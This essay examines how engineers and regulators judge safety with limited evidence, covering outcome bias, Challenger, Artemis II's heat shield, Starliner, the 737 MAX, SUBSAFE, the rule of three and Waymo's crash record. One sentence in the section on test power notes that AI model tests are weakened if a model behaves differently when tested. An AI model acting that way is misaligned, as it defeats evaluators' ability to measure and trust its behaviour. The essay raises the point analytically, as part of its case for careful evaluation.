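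Leaders seem able to make organisations less likely to grow used to faults. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research on a database of in-flight anomalies from NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised more near misses as near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, so another change at the same time, such as a recent accident, could explain part of it. But experiments found a similar effect. MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after reading short messages about accountability, the significance of the project or avoiding risk.

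### Judging a decision by how it ended

The near-miss results are an example of outcome bias, in which people rate the same decision as better when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates a list of 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated it 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

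Across all matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in only 9%. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, although as a group those seven had let it affect their ratings.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but the result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases online with 692 people, with predictions and analysis registered in advance. The gap in ratings between success and failure was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The effect was probably larger partly because each person saw only one ending, whereas the students in 1988 saw both, and many remembered their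 earlier rating and repeated it. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64 standard deviations.

Outcomes are sometimes useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can reveal something the decision maker knew and the person judging the decision did not, and that a series of results can improve an estimate of the odds. Both points apply to NASA, where managers had more information than outsiders and each flight tested the same joint. The mistake is to treat a result as stronger evidence than it is, and a single safe flight is weak evidence.

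### A record against a prediction

Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a fault is harmless or that it destroys one flight in fifty. If flights are independent and conditions stay the same, 24 safe flights in a row should lower the chance that the fault is dangerous from 50% to 38%. It would take about 146 safe flights to bring that chance below 5%, more than the shuttle ever made. Managers defending the foam in 2002 could cite 112 flights without dangerous damage. Someone who had first thought it equally likely that the foam was harmless or that it would destroy one flight in a hundred should still have put the chance that it was dangerous at about 25% after those flights.

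A record of successful flights is some evidence of safety, but that evidence builds up slowly, while confidence seems to build up fast. Confidence also grows without anyone's effort, because every flight that returns gives the people who want to continue another fact to cite, whether or not they understand the fault. The people who want to stop have only a prediction, and a correct prediction of a moderate risk will usually look wrong. If the chance of losing Challenger that morning was 13%, as three statisticians later estimated, the launch would have succeeded about seven times in eight. Boisjoly would then have looked like an engineer who had nearly cancelled a successful flight for no reason.

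Stopping the launch would not have proved Boisjoly right either. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked people to judge a man who took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 on average when told that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when told that it would have won. A gambler can find out whether a declined bet would have won, but nobody can find out what would have happened to a shuttle that stayed on the ground that morning. An engineer who prevents a disaster by objecting therefore gets no credit for it, while everyone sees the problems the delay causes.

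The remaining way to support a warning is to run tests, but NASA was reluctant to allow time for them. After the fourth flight it declared the shuttle "operational", meaning that the test period was over. From then on, according to Vaughan, the booster team could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the joint behaved as it did, as long as the team had strong data in favour of flying. In NASA's engineering culture, engineers also had to support every recommendation with numbers, including a recommendation to wait. Vaughan argues that it was reasonable to require numbers to justify a launch, but that engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough to stop one.

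None of these experiments varied who had to justify the decision, so they do not show how much changing the burden of proof would help. People do value caution in some settings. *Better safe than sorry* reports four studies in which participants judged decisions such as whether to order an evacuation below a dam that might fail. When the dam held, many still rated the decision to evacuate as better than the decision not to. It may matter that the choice there was about whether to protect people, while at NASA launching was the default and the engineers were asking for an exception.

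### The case for discounting warnings

An organisation that stopped for every warning would never do anything. Each shuttle launch involved 60 million components, and engineers expected every flight to come back with damage that needed analysis. If engineers raised 20 concerns before a typical launch, and one concern in a thousand would prove fatal if ignored, stopping for every concern would ground every flight to prevent a loss on about 2% of them. Vaughan's proposal that a hunch should be enough to stop a launch has the same problem unless engineers use it rarely.

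Engineers learn about any new machine by finding something unexpected, analysing it and adjusting their limits, and most of the time nothing terrible follows. After an accident it is easy to call this process normalization of deviance, but it is harder to tell beforehand whether engineers are sliding into danger. That is why people disagreed when The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* applied the phrase to the heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule before the Artemis II crew flew.

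But the need to discount most warnings is a poor defence of the Challenger decision, because this warning was so unusual. NASA had cancelled launches many times for other reasons, but according to Vaughan, engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the eve of the flight. Managers who had to ignore many routine concerns could still have treated the first such recommendation in 25 launches as a different sort of evidence. Nor does a false alarm always make people ignore the next one. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. The researchers found no sign that the first alarm had made people less willing to evacuate for the second.

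## When is it sound to keep operating with a known fault?

On 1 April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in a capsule whose heat shield it knew to be faulty. Supporters and opponents of the flight, Artemis II, agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether NASA understood the fault well enough to fly with it. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who thought the flight safe enough, still called the part "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts (Wattles, *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*).

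### Why the first shield cracked

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles per hour, and its heat shield has to withstand temperatures of up to 5,000 °F. The shield is 16.5 feet across and is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin containing silica fibres. As Avcoat heats up, its surface chars and wears away evenly, while gas from the layers beneath escapes through the char and carries off heat. When Orion came back from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022, chunks of char had broken off in more than 100 places. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, also describes unexpected melting in the bolts between the capsule and its service module. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe.

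NASA traced the damage to trapped gas. Artemis I had made a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere and rises again before its final descent. During the rise, the heating eased and porous char stopped forming, but the material underneath was still hot enough to give off gas. Pressure from the trapped gas cracked the Avcoat. Engineers ran 121 tests and reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a facility that blasts samples with extremely hot gas. Some of the best evidence came from the flown shield, where about 6% of the area, by Olivas's figure, happened to be permeable to gas and none of that area had cracked.

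NASA had tested the skip reentry on the ground before Artemis I, but with more intense heating than the capsule met in flight. The extra heat kept the char porous and let the gas escape, so the shield passed despite a fault that appears only under milder heating.

### The same shield on a new path

Technicians had fitted the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew. It had no permeable areas, because NASA had wanted the bonds between the blocks and the capsule to be easier to test. By NASA's own explanation, this shield was therefore more likely to crack than the first one if it flew the same path.

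Replacing Orion's heat shield would have delayed Artemis II by 18 months or more, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. NASA kept the shield and changed the re-entry path. Orion would rise less between its two dips into the atmosphere, which would cut the time at high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, according to Marín (2026) in *Artemisa II*. According to NASA's *Testing*, the aim was to limit the time Orion spent in the temperature range where the Artemis I shield had cracked. The sustained heating would be stronger, which engineers wanted because it would keep the char porous. In laboratory tests of the new heating pattern, gas escaped and the cracks did not form. But the new path shortened Orion's range, which left it less able to steer around bad weather at the landing site.

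NASA did not test the new path on an uncrewed flight first. Officials considered such a test too expensive, according to Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026). They also pointed out that a new way of making the blocks would bring its own uncertainties.

In spring 2024 NASA asked an independent team to check the investigation. The team's leader, Paul Hill, had directed the shuttle's return to flight after Columbia. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026), Hill says he expected to tell the engineers that their plan would never work, but was happily surprised that "they had a better story". After three months the team agreed with NASA about the cause.

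### What the critics wanted

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He accepted that trapped gas had cracked the Avcoat. But a crack is dangerous only if it grows until a large piece breaks off, and he argued that NASA could not predict whether this would happen.

NASA's engineers relied on the Crack Indication Tool, a program that estimates when Avcoat will begin to crack. Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, objected that they had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across and then applied it to a curved shield 16.5 feet wide. The tool treats heat as flowing in only one direction and leaves out vibration and air pressure. Avcoat's permeability, which determines how much gas pressure builds up, can also vary by a factor of 1,000 or more within one block. Camarda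 compared the tool to Crater, the formula that engineers had used far outside the range of its data to judge the damage to Columbia. In a reply reprinted in Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, Camarda cited a finding by NASA's own engineering safety centre that the analysis could not accurately predict how cracks start and spread in flight.

Camarda also argued that a different path "would do little" to prevent the damage. By his reading of a NASA chart, 40 to 45% of the medium and large chunks had come off Artemis I during the first dip, before the rise that NASA blamed.

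The essayist Maciej Cegłowski also opposed putting a crew on board. Another critic, Ed Pope, an expert in heat-resistant materials, told Scientific American that the chance of a shield failure was between one in five and one in 50 (*NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*). Camarda put the danger to the crew at between one in 20 and one in 50 (Wise, 2026, *A Manned NASA Rocket Is About to Take Off for the Moon*). Both men therefore thought the astronauts would probably come home.

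Olivas conceded that the tool could not predict how cracks grow. But he trusted its predictions of when cracking would start, because it had matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield. Stephen Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, also supported the flight, though he told Wattles that the risk was moderate, not low.

Camarda wanted a model that covered heat, gas, stress and cracking together. Scotti had built the closest thing to one, but by Camarda's account even that could not predict when chunks of the shield would break off. If NASA had required such a prediction before flying, no available model would have met the standard, however safe the shield was. An uncrewed flight could have supplied direct evidence, so the lack of one is a stronger objection than the lack of a model.

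### The meeting of 8 January 2026

Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, invited Camarda and Olivas to a three-hour meeting at headquarters with the engineers and two journalists. Isaacman said afterwards that the meeting had only reaffirmed his confidence. Camarda recalls that Isaacman opened by saying the decision to fly a crew was final. Camarda had been given one day with the technical documents, and he says nobody let him present his case. But Olivas told Krishna (2026), in *Artemis II's last test*, that during the review he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done for him. He had serious doubts when he arrived at the meeting, but they were gone by the end.

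Stahl reports that both men appeared to accept the decision afterwards, but Camarda's written account shows that he did not. Camarda also complained that NASA had given Hill's team no money for its own tests and had blacked out almost all of the team's report.

If Camarda is right about how the meeting opened, the burden of proof had shifted to the critics by then. But NASA had already spent about two years building a case for flying, including tests that could have undermined it. Before Challenger, the engineers at Thiokol had one evening to argue against launching.

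### If a whole block came off

Olivas agreed with Camarda that NASA lacked a complete physical account of the fault. An analysis that did not require such an account changed his mind. NASA's engineers assumed that a whole block of Avcoat had come off and calculated how the heat would affect the carbon-fibre structure underneath. According to Krishna, they found that the structure would hold and the crew would return safely. In tests, the same material had briefly survived re-entry temperatures.

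This kind of argument is much better than a prediction that no block will come off, because it still holds if one does. The managers who launched Challenger also had a fallback, the secondary O-ring, but earlier tests had given them reason to doubt it.

Camarda dismissed the test of the structure as a "Hail Mary" at the end of the meeting. He gave no calculation showing that the structure would fail, and Zimmerman could not tell whether Camarda's objections covered it. Still, a sample under a torch is a poor stand-in for a whole capsule under pressure and vibration, and one missing block is not the worst case if its loss exposes the blocks around it. Scotti also admitted that nobody had put the structure there as a backup, so NASA was lucky to have it.

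### Nine spots instead of 103

Orion splashed down safely on 10 April 2026, and Navy divers photographed the shield from below, as NASA's *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown* (2026) records. The safe return is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the chance of losing the crew was 5%, Camarda's higher figure, or 0.5%. A safe return had a probability of 95% in the first case and 99.5% in the second:

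likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.955

The odds that the higher risk estimate is correct therefore fall by about 4.5%, which lowers its probability from 50% to 48.8%. Someone who agreed with Camarda before the flight had almost no reason to change their mind after the safe return.

The inspection is far more informative. On 15 October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. It had nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I (EconoTimes, *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss*, 2026). The day before splashdown, Krishna quoted Howard Hu, Orion's programme manager, as predicting some char loss but much less than on Artemis I. Camarda had predicted little improvement. If the new path had prevented only the damage that came after the first dip, and Camarda's percentages held for all the spots, more than 40 should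 have remained.

That comparison is rough, because Camarda was counting medium and large chunks and the new path also changed the first dip. But the second shield was less permeable than the first, so it should have done worse on the old path. Suppose a result this good had a 1 in 2 chance if NASA was right about the cause and a 1 in 20 chance if it was wrong. The inspection would then multiply the odds that NASA was right by ten. It would take about 50 safe returns in a row to shift the odds by the same factor towards a 0.5% risk and away from a 5% risk.

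The drop in the number of spots is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. Any damage that depends on time at high temperature would also have decreased, although that time fell by only about a third while the number of spots fell by nine-tenths. NASA has also compared only two flown shields, and its engineers are still cutting samples from the second and scanning its interior. Marín reports no wear this time around the bolts that melted before, but this doesn't help test the explanation, because NASA had changed their design and added insulation.

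The inspection also did not test Camarda's claim that nobody could predict how a large crack would grow, or the claim that the structure would survive without a block. Before the landing, Camarda told Wattles he mainly feared that a safe flight would convince NASA's leaders their way of making decisions was sound.

### Starliner: a bad launch and a careful return

Two years earlier, NASA had faced a known fault with a crew already in space. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. As it approached the station, it leaked helium and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. The crew and controllers got four of them working again. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but engineers could not be sure how the thrusters would behave on the way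 home.

Boeing argued that Starliner could bring the astronauts back safely. NASA decided in August that the uncertainty was too great for a crew and sent the capsule home empty. It landed without serious trouble in September. Wilmore and Williams waited until March 2025 to return on a SpaceX capsule, so a test flight planned for about eight days became a nine-month stay.

We rarely learn what would have happened without a cautious decision, but in this case we did. A crew on board would probably have survived. The wait was still justified, because NASA could not predict how the thrusters would perform when it made the decision, and it had another spacecraft available that mainly required more time.

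The decision to launch Starliner with a crew is much harder to defend. Thrusters had failed on its earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA and Boeing went ahead without establishing the root cause. In February 2026 NASA published the results of an investigation, classed the mission as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and criticised leadership and culture as well as hardware. Everyone survived in both cases, so we can't tell from the outcomes which decision was sound.

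### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on that flight the sensor was wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to cut power to the motor that MCAS controlled, and Boeing began rewriting the software.

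In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off the same software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots cut the power to the motor, as the order prescribed, but could not regain control, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. A committee of the House of Representatives made the forecast public in December 2019.

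The forecast is less damning than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing expected to grow to several thousand aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service at the time, so it implied perhaps a few per cent chance of another crash in the months Boeing needed. An official could have thought that tolerable. But the first crash had come only 17 months after the model entered service, when even fewer were flying, which was a reason to suspect that the true rate was much higher. The interim safeguard also depended on pilots recognising a confusing failure and responding correctly within seconds, and passengers had no other protection if the pilots failed to do so.

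Unlike the managers before Challenger, the people responsible for the 737 MAX soon had a good idea of the cause. They knew what to repair, but that did not make the aircraft safe to fly before the repair was done.

### Submarines that need evidence to dive

The US Navy built its SUBSAFE programme around the question of what a crew may do with incomplete evidence. The submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul the shipyard had checked 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that this did not delay the ship, and 14% fell below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard when it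 dived.

Under SUBSAFE, a submarine may not dive to its full depth until the Navy has certified its hull and its systems for keeping water out and returning to the surface. Certification requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements, inspections or tests that someone else can verify. A missing record counts against the submarine even if the part is good. The Navy can still accept a part that departs from the specification, but the manager responsible for cost and schedule needs the agreement of separate technical and safety authorities.

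By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The programme does not account for all of this improvement, since many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats and submarine design improved greatly over the same period. Still, six decades without losing a certified submarine shows that a navy can withhold by default and keep its ships at sea. This is easier because SUBSAFE applies its strict standard only to flooding and recovery, whereas NASA has to make a case for an entire spacecraft.

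### Judging the decision without the ending

A fair judgment of these decisions must start from what people knew at the time, what they predicted and what else they could have done. The outcome is then evidence of whether their estimates were good. Judging those estimates is much easier if people wrote down a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as Hu's forecast of less char loss.

Four features seem to separate the better decisions from the worse ones.

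| Decision | Had tests confirmed the cause? | What protected people if the analysis was wrong? | Could they stop? | Were the judges independent of the schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Challenger | Only in part | A backup ring already in doubt | Yes, by waiting | No |
| Keep the 737 MAX flying | Largely | Pilots' reactions | Yes, by grounding it | Formally, but the FAA relied on Boeing's data |
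| Return Starliner empty | Only in part | Nobody was on board | Yes, another capsule was available | Partly, since NASA overruled Boeing |
| Fly Artemis II with a crew | Yes, on the ground | A structure tested in the laboratory | Only before launch | Partly |

Protection that works even if the analysis is wrong seems the most valuable of the four. Challenger and the 737 MAX lacked it, while Starliner's astronauts had it because the capsule returned without them. A way to stop is of little use unless people have agreed beforehand when to use it. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX on any day that winter, but it didn't. Independence is also not enough by itself, since the FAA did not sell airliners and still let the 737 MAX fly. The Artemis II review was less independent than it looked, because NASA chose the reviewers and withheld most of what they wrote.

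None of this properly tests the four features, because they come from the same few famous cases they are supposed to explain. A better test would take every fault an organisation formally accepted over some period, have people score each decision on the four features without knowing how it turned out, and compare the scores with the accidents.

The table also leaves out how often people intend to take the risk, which matters because even a small chance of disaster adds up over many flights. Shuttle managers accepted the O-ring and foam problems flight after flight, with no planned end. NASA planned to fly one crew with the dense Avcoat and then replace it. The blocks for Artemis III are more permeable, which should remove the known fault, but no capsule has yet returned from the Moon with that version. Engineers have tested it on the ground, but they had also ground-tested the Artemis I shield,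 and its fault still appeared in flight.

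## How much evidence does it take to show that a system is safe?

Before the Challenger accident, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000, according to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

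The shuttle had made 24 flights without a loss, but this record could hardly settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were.

### The rule of three

A clean record can still rule out high failure rates. Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians often treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

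(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such test runs. The bound isn't the most likely rate, and it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, since that chance would also depend on a starting estimate of the rate.

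For the 24 shuttle flights, the bound is about 12%, or one flight in eight. The flight record alone could not rule out a risk twelve times as high as the engineers' estimate, and the true risk may have been near that limit. According to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE, a later NASA study used three decades of flight experience to estimate the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. At those odds, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely.

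| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 flights | 300 flights |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 300,000 flights |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The shuttle fleet made 135 flights in 30 years, so even a record with no accidents could not have shown that the risk per flight was below 1 in 100.

### A billion hours without a failure

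Civil aviation has a far stricter target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most commonly quoted figure, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because if a critical system only just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and every airliner has many critical systems. But to demonstrate that rate by testing, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

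Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether software could be shown to be safe with less evidence. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and the input that exposes a mistake may be extremely rare.

One possible shortcut is to test a program, repair each fault that appears, and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one fault, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once they had removed 23 faults, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly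 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption of independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and some of them failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers seem to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Testers could not establish that very reliable versions fail independently, because they could run the software for 100 years and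 probably never see a joint failure, even if joint failures were 1,000 times as common as they had assumed.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record implies about future reliability. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

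The software may still be reliable. Telephone switches in the US reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year for a long time, and most airliners have excellent records. But a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, pointed out that when the FAA certifies a new aircraft, it has to tell whether that type will be as safe as most others or one of the rare ones that kill many people before anyone corrects the design.

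Regulators can respond by changing the standard of proof. The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit on errors because its writers knew of no trustworthy way to check one. It asked instead for good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than was needed.

It is better to design the whole system so that nobody has to rely on such a figure. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection as well. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Testers may be able to run that many on a shutdown system, because it acts only in emergencies and they can simulate emergencies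 far more often than real ones occur.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Self-driving cars began with the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers did. Americans had suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. When the paper was published, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

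Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash counts alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The following counts are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
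|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |

Waymo therefore had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with any injury. Luck can't explain differences this large. Even if its cars would normally have had eight or nine serious crashes and had only three by chance, eight or nine would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

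The human crash figures involve some judgment. Waymo raised its estimate of human injury crashes because about a third of them go unreported. Without this adjustment, the injury crash rate for Waymo's cars would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious crashes or crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes those comparisons somewhat unfavourable to its cars.

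Waymo has an interest in the result, but an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has also studied its crashes. The study, described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial bumps, and kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

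These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same city streets, but they do not yet show a reduction in deaths. At the national rate, about three people would have died over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly fail the usual statistical test. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately. A large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but a car could avoid ordinary crashes and still fail in a rare, lethal way.

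The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a system can beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Other robotaxi companies do not publish how far their cars have driven, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Collecting this evidence before the cars carried passengers would have required driving them empty for hundreds of millions of miles. If an authority had demanded 275 million failure-free miles first, the cars would probably still not be carrying passengers.

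### How likely was the test to find the fault?

Many safety tests look for a particular kind of fault instead of counting failures in use. The important property of such a test is its power, the chance that it finds a fault that is present. Suppose companies submit 1,000 new control systems for testing and 200 of them have a serious fault. The test finds 60% of serious faults and never raises a false alarm.

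It catches 120 of the faulty systems and passes the other 80. It also passes all 800 sound ones. Of the 880 systems with a clean result, 80 are faulty:

80 ÷ 880 ≈ 9%

So a system that passes still has a 9% chance of a serious fault. The likelihood ratio from the fuel-valve example gives the same answer. A single test would have to find about 96% of serious faults to bring this chance below 1%. Three tests with 60% power would reduce it to 1.6% if each had an independent chance of finding the fault. Running the same test three times might not reduce it at all, because the same 80 systems could pass every time.

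People usually have to guess how powerful a test is. They can plant known faults and count how many the test finds, but they can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of. The ground tests of the first Artemis heat shield had almost no power to find its real weakness because they used too much heat. Tests of AI models have a similar problem if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

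A trial with low statistical power can also miss a real benefit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if self-driving cars killed 20% fewer people than human drivers, a trial of about five billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing it. If the cars were withheld until shown safe, half of such trials would needlessly delay them. Raising the chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles of driving.

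### What can stand in for a long test

Physical understanding is the best substitute, because it can be used to predict what will happen in conditions that nobody has tried. But a calculation can include sound physics and still depend on a curve fitted to past data. The model that predicted how much rubber hot gas would remove from the shuttle's O-rings used sound physics to estimate the heat. Its formula for the damage, however, was a 0.58 power of that heat, chosen because it fitted data on a similar material. Feynman noted that some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Such a curve can summarise past damage, but gives little reason for confidence outside the conditions that produced the data.

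A mathematical proof can provide similar assurance for software, and a computer can check each step. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. A proof that the 737 MAX's software followed its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the specification allowed the software to push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

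Engineers also allow for unknowns by adding a safety margin. A bridge that can hold three times its expected load may survive unusually heavy traffic or a weak piece of steel. NASA claimed a safety factor of three for the O-rings because the gas had burned through only a third of the rubber that had to burn before a ring failed in a test. Feynman called this a strange use of the term. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

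Feynman found a disappearing safety margin in the shuttle's main engines too. The original rule, borrowed from aviation, required two sample engines to run for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. For one set of turbine blades, NASA ended up with a limit equivalent to 1,375 seconds at full power, the same running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Some of its staff then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure. Margins are even less useful for most software, which can handle a very heavy load but fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs.

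Similar systems can provide far more data than a new one. A range safety officer studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. These records supported the engineers' estimate much better than 24 shuttle flights could. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

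The comparison works when a new design inherits the old one's parts and repairs. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give the example of the Delta rocket. Its predecessor, Thor, failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and Delta started with few hidden problems. For software, nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A company's past success is also weaker evidence than it seems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knows only that a method has worked in all ten previous projects should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail in the next.

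Engineers can also estimate the risk of a new system from the failure rates of its parts. The total will be too low if they leave out a way for the parts to damage each other, as happened when foam from the tank damaged Columbia's wing. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what such a model, even a detailed one, would have predicted at the time. In nuclear power, a well-known American study put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of a reactor's operation, but the world has had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

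Staged use means releasing a system to a few people first and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco two years later. Staged use limits the harm from common faults but cannot reveal rare ones. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in the next million uses.

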